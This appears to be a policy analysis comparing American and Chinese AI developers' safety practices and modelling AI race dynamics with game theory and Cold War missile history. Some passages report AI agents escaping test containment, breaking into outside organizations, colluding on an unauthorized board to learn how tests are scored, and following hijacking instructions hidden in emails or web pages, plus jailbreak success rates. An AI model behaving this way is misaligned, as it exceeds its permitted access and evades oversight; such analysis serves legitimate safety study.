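| Disclosed incidents | That a particular safeguard failed | Failures nobody noticed or reported |
| Tests of released models | How well the finished safeguards work | What happened before release |

How to rank this evidence is debatable. Staff accounts describe daily practice most directly, but outsiders can rarely check them, whereas anyone with a model's weights can repeat a test of it.

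A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, but allowed itself to redact or summarize the results. Developers also sometimes change their frameworks without announcing it, as *Silent Revision* (2026) discusses. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development is so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

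### Chinese rules and disclosures

China has more binding AI rules than its critics often suggest. Developers must register public-facing AI products with the cyberspace regulator and pass a security assessment before deployment, according to the CNAS report *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026). In May 2026 the regulator and two other government bodies issued rules for *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The rules name "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, head of the safety research group Concordia AI, said would be the first in the world.

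Remler calls this system "an instrument of political control" and denies that it is about safety in the Western sense. *China Chatbot 26* makes the narrower point that a substantial part of the required tests measures conformity with the Communist Party's definition of safety. A company can do well on that part by training its model to avoid forbidden political topics, without learning whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Remler's description fits the older content rules better than the rules for agents, since blocking a runaway program has little to do with censorship.

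China's national safety framework, updated in September 2026, lists the risk that models will deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire resources without permission. But the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no requirements based on a model's capability, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The Indian Express reported these findings in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

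The firm also reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine models had results available by launch. The firm did not count general statements that a company had tested a model.

SemiAnalysis calculated this percentage by counting each version of a model separately, without applying a main model's result to its other sizes. A company that published test results for its flagship model but not for ten smaller versions would therefore score about 9 percent. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, and said that a company may have run tests without publishing the results. It gave no comparable figure for American developers. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with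 published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

Some Chinese researchers do run such tests. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sets "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. The laboratory's first evaluation found that no model it tested had crossed a red line, and it published an updated version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026. This work shows that the expertise exists in China, but not that commercial developers use it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

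There are more recent signs of effort. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the count is weak evidence about companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter has also reported a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on offensive cyber uses of Moonshot's Kimi, and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai and MiniMax described their approach to safety in their stock market listing documents, which *AI Safety in China #25* calls a new channel of visibility. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a prospectus deserves somewhat more trust than a press release. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote in December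 that it was becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat safety as a side issue.

### How Chinese models perform in tests

The strongest evidence against Chinese developers comes from tests of their released models. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The evaluators used publicly known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

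CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explains that the agent may then, for example, send the attacker its user's private data. Remler cites CAISI's finding that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions.

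DeepSeek had not fixed the problem by the following spring. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill could get past V4 Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, on subjects including terrorism and chemical and biological weapons. One public jailbreak, written for the previous model, worked without changes. This is unusually good evidence about DeepSeek's safety practice as well as its product. Even routine tests with known jailbreaks would have revealed the weakness, so DeepSeek either didn't run them or released the model anyway.

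Part of the result may have an innocent explanation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, so its developer gets less protection from work on refusals. But this doesn't explain the weakness to hijacking, which harms the developer's own customers.

Chinese evaluators have found similar weaknesses. A major state-affiliated think tank concluded that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, tracks a risk index for many models. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it found consistently low risk in OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, while risk in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined. These findings are harder to dismiss as American propaganda. The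 later declines also suggest that Chinese developers pay some attention to safety.

A model that refuses more requests isn't always safer. According to The Standard, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on its systems because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

### American developers by the same standard

American developers face fewer requirements from their national government. Federal evaluation of new models is largely voluntary, though a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The federal government can still act forcefully. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5.

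The leading American companies publish much more about safety than their Chinese competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued safety reports for some of their major models, and all five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) have published frameworks. The institute, an American nonprofit, found no such framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The overall scores below are on a scale of 0 to 4.3.

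| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States/Britain | 2.01 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D | No |
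| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) identified the four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey, and they have the four lowest scores. Their safety practices may be worse, or the reviewers may have had less evidence to credit. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, so its reviewers' standards may be stricter than most. Still, xAI ranked below two Chinese companies and a French company came last, so nationality is a poor substitute for looking at each developer.

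American disclosures also reveal weaknesses. The institute found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' approval. It also concluded that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not reliably reflect what those companies do.

Employees can supply some of the information that company reports leave out. According to the page carrying Thorbecke's column, employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly worried in late 2026 that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely. Such warnings are useful evidence, but an analyst who simply counted them would penalize the country where employees can speak more freely. Even there, that freedom has limits. The institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement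 agreement, though it found no clear channel at Z.ai for employees to report problems.

### What the 2026 agent incidents reveal

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluation group, later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

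Both companies' containment failed in these incidents. Their disclosures also show how they report failures. The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore deserves little credit for the first warning, but more for the detailed reports that followed in August, because it allowed outsiders to examine what the agents had done.

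A simple formula explains why the number of disclosures is a poor measure of safety:

Disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share reported

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, notices eight and reports four, while another has 40, notices four and reports one. Judged by reports alone, the second appears four times as safe, although it had four times as many incidents. A third developer that had one incident and reported it would have the same public record as the second.

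Outside testers have found most of the publicly reported failures of Chinese models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at UK AISI, The Standard reported. Moonshot began a review after researchers used its Kimi agents to obtain instructions for assassinations and biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The review is some evidence that Moonshot responds to outside findings. But Chinese developers have not published anything comparable to OpenAI's August account of a real attack by its own agents.

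They may have had no such attack to report. Their agents may also have been less capable, or the companies may have missed an attack, hidden it or told only the government. China's recently revised rules require network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities (Inside Privacy, *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime*), but a foreign analyst would not normally see those reports. Kendra Schaefer, a technology specialist at the consultancy Trivium China, expects that after a major incident Beijing would close itself off, as it did over COVID-19, rather than share what had happened (Trivium China, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). If she is right, China would be nearly as likely to stay silent after a serious incident as without one.

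### Behind, unaccountable and silent

People who argue that China's AI developers must be skipping safety work rely on three premises: that the developers are behind, that they are unaccountable, and that they have published little about safety.

**The rival is behind.** This is well supported, since tests put the best open Chinese models four to eight months behind the best released American ones. A developer six months behind could make up about a quarter of the gap by skipping six weeks of testing. Safety tests also take computing time, which Chinese companies are short of. But a developer that is behind can copy the leader's safety methods, learn from its accidents and reach the most dangerous abilities later. The leader may also cut corners to protect its position. Being behind is therefore a possible motive for cutting corners, but the formal models of racing that link rivalry to lower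 safety don't establish that a particular company did so.

The premise that Chinese AI companies are unaccountable is wrong in general but has more force for catastrophic risks. The companies face little scrutiny from independent journalists, courts or legislators, and Remler argues that none of them could refuse a demand from the Party. But they do answer to the state, which can keep a product off the market. The state has enforced political limits on AI for longer than it has regulated dangerous capabilities, so a developer may have more to fear from its model's answer about Taiwan than from a weak defense against hijacking. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing officials didn't consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk. The officials may have judged the danger carefully or given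 more weight to the commercial benefits.

**DeepSeek has published little about its safety work**, even allowing for the way SemiAnalysis counted. But Chinese law directs most safety paperwork to regulators, and a careful company may have little to gain by publishing it. According to Mint, DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and adversarial tests throughout development, though it would probably say so whether or not it did.

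The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, because a developer could be behind, answer mainly to the Party, publish almost nothing and still test its models thoroughly. The argument is persuasive mainly because each premise makes the conclusion easier to imagine. The repeated failures of DeepSeek's safeguards are much better evidence, but they justify only the narrower conclusion that DeepSeek has neglected protection against misuse and hijacking. They are weak evidence about whether the company checks for misaligned goals during training, and weaker still about ByteDance or a secret state project.

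An analyst could test the broader claim by looking for behavior that would differ between a careful developer and a careless one. A careful one might delay a launch at a visible commercial cost, fix a known jailbreak in its next model, or let outside testers examine a version before release. The staged release of GLM-5.3 is a small piece of evidence in Z.ai's favor, while the unchanged jailbreak counts against DeepSeek.

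### The same suspicion in China

Chinese observers can similarly argue that American laboratories must be putting profit before safety, because they want to protect their lead, answer to investors, and keep their weights secret. According to Trivium, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed Amodei's call in September for slower development as a "self-serving bid for profit". Around the same time, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure.

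The Chinese version of this presumption has some stronger evidence, because American companies have disclosed real attacks by their own agents. But it has the same logical gap. OpenAI keeps its weights secret for commercial and security reasons, so an outsider can't infer from the secrecy how well the company tests them. An observer in Beijing who treated the incident reports as proof of unusual recklessness would also be penalizing the companies for reporting them.

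Chinese specialists also object to having Americans set the standard. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that Washington defines alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns in the same collection that talk of an AI race increases mistrust. Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. A refusal to adopt an American safety rule is therefore poor evidence that China wants no rule.

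### How the presumption enters policy

Some companies have made their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

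Anthropic's policy depends more on its competitive position. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies cited conditions that depended on competitors.

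A serious argument for such clauses is that if a rival releases a dangerous system anyway, a careful company that stops may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But the clauses also let a company relax a safeguard based on an estimate of its rival. To apply its clause properly, OpenAI would need to know how capable the rival's system is and how well its safeguards work. It could test both if the model's weights were public, but for a closed model it might have to rely on the rival's reputation. Anthropic would need a reliable estimate of its lead, including over models that competitors haven't released. If either company filled the gaps by presuming that China cuts corners, it could lower its own standards without any change in Chinese practice.

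The same presumption affects the debate about pausing. In an interview with The New York Times in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance asked whether China would keep going if the United States paused, leaving Americans subject to AI that China controlled. The question is reasonable, but it concerns China's intentions, which can't be inferred from the absence of published Chinese test results. China requires security assessments before deployment and US federal law generally doesn't, which counts against the stronger claim that China has no limits comparable to America's. But those assessments aren't tied to dangerous capabilities.

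Officials have had few tests of their own to rely on. Remler counted only three published Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all released weeks or months after the models, and recommended publishing one within 72 hours of each model's release. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify, and none of the companies has committed to stopping first.

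## When more information slows a race and when it speeds one up

In mathematical models of racing, better visibility into a rival's program slows the race only under certain conditions, even if states race partly because they can't see each other's programs. Unlike in the decision table for a single planner, both sides in these models choose how careful to be, so a fact that reassures one state may alarm the other.

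### A race that is safer in the dark

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

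A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − h, where h stands for *enmity*. When h is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when h is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In their results for two teams, given below, safety can't exceed 1 and the chance of disaster can't fall below 0.

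| What the teams know | Safety the winner chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, even their own | µ ÷ 2h | 1 − µ ÷ 2h |
| Only their own | own capability ÷ (1 + h) | 1 − 2µ ÷ 3(1 + h) if µ is below 1 + h; otherwise (1 + h)² ÷ 3µ² |
| Both | lead ÷ h | 1 − µ ÷ 3h, plus (µ − h)³ ÷ 3hµ² if µ is above h |

When both capabilities are known, the formula for the leader's safety comes from the laggard's choice. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake only by choosing less than s minus the lead, so its payoff from overtaking is at most s minus the lead. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − h) × s. The two payoffs are equal when s is the lead divided by h. If the leader chose any higher safety, the laggard would cut its own safety to get ahead.

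Suppose h is 1 and the leader's capability is 1.5. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.3, it chooses complete safety. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.3, it cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Learning a rival's capability can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the teams are.

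The next table averages over all the capabilities the two teams might have. A high µ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

| Enmity (h) | Maximum capability (µ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak. But a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ rises. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams also take large risks if they are close in capability, and such pairs are more common than two weak teams. With low enmity and a low µ, however, knowing both capabilities is safer, because a trailing team that can accept losing is quicker to stop trying to catch up.

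Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowing more about capabilities, including one's own, increases the danger. Teams are always safest when they know nothing, but a state that loses sight of a rival's program still knows a lot about its own. The relevant comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where more information can either increase or reduce the danger.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

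In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states again trade safety against performance, which is capability minus safety, but now

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. States have more reason to cut corners when m is high. Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.9, and one then cuts its level to 0.8. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52 percent if m is 1, to 65 percent if m is 6 and to 88 percent if m is 20.

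Emery-Xu and colleagues found that decisiveness (m) determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, open capabilities are safer when m is below about 6, and hidden ones are safer above that. As m falls, evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, because cutting corners gains them little. States that don't know each other's capabilities adjust more slowly. Weak ones still take risks, and luck now lets them win more often.

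It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in a new field, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one. Frontier developers have mostly been improving a known method, which suggests that decisiveness has risen. But the ranking of released models changes within weeks, so no lead has yet proved decisive. A government that believes a few months will decide who controls superintelligence will act as if decisiveness were high, even if it isn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could add to the danger in this way.

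The basic version of their model also counts only the winner's safety. That fits AI poorly, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 although no one had won a race. Their paper includes a second version that also counts the loser's safety, because real races often proceed as a series of tests, as the Space Race did. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. If the loser accounts for half the risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows either side's capabilities, the formula gives a safety level 45 percent lower than in the basic version.

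### The belief at which a careful state starts to race

A state may also be unsure whether its rival wants to race at all. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modeled two governments that choose at the same time whether to build new weapons. Most governments in the model would prefer that neither side build, but they fear being left behind. The table applies this game to AI, with illustrative payoffs for one government.

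| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Develop carefully | 0 | −65 |
| Race | −15 | −20 |

Racing costs this government 20, in money and in the risk of an accident of its own. It gains 5 if it gets ahead of a careful rival and loses 65 if a racing rival leaves it behind. Let p be the chance that the rival races. The expected payoff is −65p from careful development and −15 − 5p from racing. The two are equal when p is 25 percent, so below that the government should be careful and above it the government should race. In general,

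Threshold = (cost of racing − gain from getting ahead) ÷ (loss from being left behind − gain from getting ahead)

If a higher estimate of accident risk raised the government's cost of racing from 20 to 35, the threshold would double to 50 percent. If instead the loss from being left behind rose to 125, the threshold would fall to 12.5 percent. A disaster caused by the rival would hurt the government whether or not it raced, so fear of one wouldn't change the threshold unless racing could stop the rival from finishing.

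Losing contact with the rival can push a planner over this threshold. Suppose analysts put p between 10 and 20 percent. Even a planner who used the high end would stay careful. If losing contact widened the range to 5 to 30 percent, that planner would race, though the midpoint had risen only from 15 to 17.5 percent.

### How a small fear spreads

The rival is making the same calculation, so a small fear can grow. Suppose neither government knows the other's cost of racing, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. A government with a cost below 5 always races, because getting ahead is worth more to it than racing costs. The 8 percent chance that the rival is such a government is enough to make any government with a cost below 10 race in self-defense. That raises the chance of facing a racing rival to 17 percent, so governments with costs below 15 also race, and the limit keeps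 rising in steps of 5. The government in the table, whose cost is 20, starts to race once p passes 25 percent. Eventually every government races, although 92 percent would have been careful if they had been sure the rival would be.

Baliga and Sjöström worked out when the fear spreads to everyone, however small the gain from getting ahead. It does if, for every cost c, the chance that a government's cost is below c is at least c divided by the loss from being left behind. The fear can stop spreading if enough governments dread racing more than they dread falling behind. Their later article, *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011), gives a formula for this case:

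Cost below which governments race = gain × highest cost ÷ (highest cost − loss + gain)

If costs in the example were spread evenly from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 60, only governments with costs below 12.5, or one in eight, would race.

Certainty about just one government can also stop the spread. If both knew that the government in the table had a cost of 20, that government could stay careful, because it would face only the 8 percent chance of an aggressive rival. A rival that didn't want to race would then have nothing to fear from it.

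If a government stood to gain more from getting ahead than it risked by racing, it would race whatever it believed about its rival, and reassurance would not slow it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the risks of racing to superintelligence outweigh the gain, because racing could lead to war, loss of control of the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They therefore call the race a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they think others will.

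*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether states race depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. In its model, two states either pause or race, and racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, both race. Between these cases, either outcome is stable under some conditions, and pausing then requires the states to trust each other. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

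### When talk is enough

Every government wants its rival to be careful, so even an aggressive government has reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can still work if each government can send a dovish or a hawkish message before it decides what to do.

Governments with a fairly low cost of racing care most about matching the rival's choice, so they send the hawkish message, which lets them know exactly what the rival will do. If both sides send it, both stay careful, because the most aggressive governments never send it. If the messages differ, both race. Peaceful governments send the dovish message, and so do the most aggressive ones, who hope to catch a peaceful rival off guard. Two peaceful governments that exchange dovish messages stay careful. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the two sides nearly always do this, and the chance of a race falls from certainty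 to almost zero.

This proves that talk can prevent a race, but not that it usually does. There is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages, and real governments may not follow such a complicated pattern. If the rival is probably aggressive, nothing it says will help. *The Hobbesian Trap* adds that a third party who wants a conflict can use talk to make the fear worse. However, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a different model and also finds that talk alone can change what states believe about each other's intentions. So it would be a mistake to dismiss the dialogue between Washington and Beijing just because their statements are easy to make.

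### Transparency that helps an attacker

Governments that don't trust what a rival says can ask for inspections, but these have drawbacks too. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. It has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and sometimes no arrangement does both. Their main results still held when they extended their model to let both sides arm.

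Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. Satellites already show where the largest data centers are, so a list of those would help an attacker very little. With a complete list, including small or hidden sites, an attacker would know what to hit to stop the whole program. Inspectors inside the buildings could learn which cooling or power equipment was easiest to sabotage. If they also examined the software to find out what a run was for, they might be able to steal the model's weights or the methods used to train it. Power readings would be less useful to an attacker but also weaker evidence of compliance.

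According to Katzke and Futerman, a state might see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence if superintelligence could disable its nuclear deterrent. It might then attack the rival's data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyber operations or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size probably couldn't be kept secret. If so, trying to hide its progress would give the rival little protection, and revealing that it was close to success might provoke the attack.

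Some analysts are optimistic about monitoring because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful while companies use the same chips to train frontier models and serve customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to limit the civilian ones. The harder it is to tell permitted work from forbidden work, the deeper inspectors have to look and the more they expose about the state being inspected.

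### The Intelligence Rising games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which people act as governments and companies competing to build AI that would transform the world. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Each game had at least four sides, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. An expert in eliciting judgments then questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen, and their answers yielded twelve patterns.

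Players commonly used espionage to steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. Races often split the players into national blocs, with the losing bloc using military force to keep the winner from deploying its system. Even when players had agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Yet the facilitators found that good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors.

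The close races, mutual suspicion and attacks on the leader in these games fit the models, but they are weak evidence that the models are right. The designers built the game around a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so its rules made some of these results more likely. "Often" and "generally" also reflect the impressions of people who ran the games, not counts. Even exact counts would apply only to these players under these rules, and players who destroy a data center in a game don't have to live through a war afterward.

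The games could provide better evidence about the effect of visibility if organizers randomly assigned players to two versions of the same scenario, one with inspectors and one without. A difference in how fast the two groups raced would show that visibility affected players' choices, though it wouldn't give the odds of a real race.

### Position, intention and safety practice

The models seem to give different results about information partly because they deal with different kinds. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. examine what happens when states learn their relative position, while Baliga and Sjöström model states that are unsure of each other's intentions.

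Whether revealing relative position is dangerous depends on how much a developer could gain by cutting safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 1 equals the most a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether. Suppose the leading American developer is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival. If the Chinese developer could gain only three months by dropping all its safety work, the lead would be 2, and the American developer could take full safety precautions and still stay ahead. If the Chinese developer could gain 12 months, the lead would be only 0.5, and with an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster would be 50 percent. Safety tests before release usually take weeks, which suggests the smaller gain. But a developer that also let poorly controlled agents run its research might gain much more.

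A large lead doesn't always reduce the risk either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

The case for hiding relative position also depends on states weighing all the possibilities when they are uncertain. A worst-case planner who can't see the rival assumes that the two are level. The formula for the leader's safety gives zero when the lead is zero, so accurate information could only make this planner more careful. If governments lean toward the worst case when they lose visibility, the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in information matters less.

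In these models, capability is also fixed and both states can observe each other equally well. But access to an AI model can help a rival copy it, which narrows the lead being measured. And American evaluators can examine the best Chinese models more closely than Chinese evaluators can examine American ones. If Washington knows that it is ahead but Beijing can't tell by how much, neither the "own capability known" results nor the "both known" results describe the situation.

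Evidence about intentions is easier to interpret. If Brookings is right that Chinese companies are competing mainly on efficiency and adoption, better visibility should lower Washington's estimate of p and make caution easier for the United States. If a secret superintelligence project exists, finding it would raise that estimate. More visibility therefore slows a race only if the rival is less eager than the state had feared.

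None of the models covers the case where a state is wrong about its rival's safety practice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team can work out how careful the other will be. Suppose instead that the leader has a lead of 0.3, that enmity is 1, and that the laggard's safety is fixed at 0.4. A leader who knows this can choose a safety level of almost 0.7 and still win. A leader who wrongly assumes that the laggard's safety is only 0.1 will stay below 0.4 to be sure of winning. This mistake doubles the chance of disaster from about 30 to about 60 percent.

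Proof that the laggard is being careful would help slow a race, but the same proof about the leader can backfire. Roussel and colleagues found conditions in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A leader that wants to reveal its restraint may have to give the laggard a reason to hold back too. *The IAEA Solution* models one such bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

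## Do high estimates make states race faster?

Governments' weapons orders partly test the models. If high estimates make a state race, it should order more weapons when its estimate of the rival rises and fewer when the estimate falls. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, American governments often ordered more after an alarm, but they rarely ordered less once it proved false.

### American missiles before and after September 1961

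American missile orders rose after Sputnik. President Eisenhower rejected most of the fallout shelters the Gaither committee had proposed, but he ordered more ICBMs and sped up Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from underwater. He also offered shorter-range missiles to European allies, and the United States eventually stationed 105 of them in Britain, Italy and Turkey. The United States had been developing all these weapons before Sputnik, so the scare mainly changed how many it bought and how soon.

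The table shows how plans for Polaris and Minuteman, a cheaper ICBM that the Air Force could keep ready to launch, changed under President Kennedy. Each Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles.

| Weapon | Eisenhower's last plan, January 1961 | Kennedy's plan, March 1961 | Force in 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman ICBMs | 540 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Polaris submarines | 19 | 29 | 41 |
| Missiles on both | 844 | 1,064 | 1,656 |

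Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he hadn't understood during the 1960 campaign that the Air Force and the CIA had different estimates. In February 1961 he told reporters that he saw no missile gap. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, but two days later McNamara sent Kennedy a draft plan that went well beyond the one from March. The March plan had added 220 missiles to Eisenhower's plan, and the final force had 592 more than the March plan.

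In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) explained why high estimates can make states race faster. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few ICBMs but had the factories to build many more. Washington had no evidence that it would, but McNamara said a planner must prepare for "the worst plausible case". The United States therefore built a large force as insurance, and by 1967 it had at least three times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union. McNamara said it wouldn't have needed so many if it had known more about Soviet plans. He defended the decision but thought it must have affected what Moscow built next, and he said this pattern of action and reaction fuels an arms race.

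This is strong evidence for worst-case planning because it comes from the official who made the decision. It also shows that seeing a rival's present forces may not be enough to prevent such planning. By late 1961 satellites had revealed how few launchers the Soviet Union had, but they couldn't reveal how many it would build.

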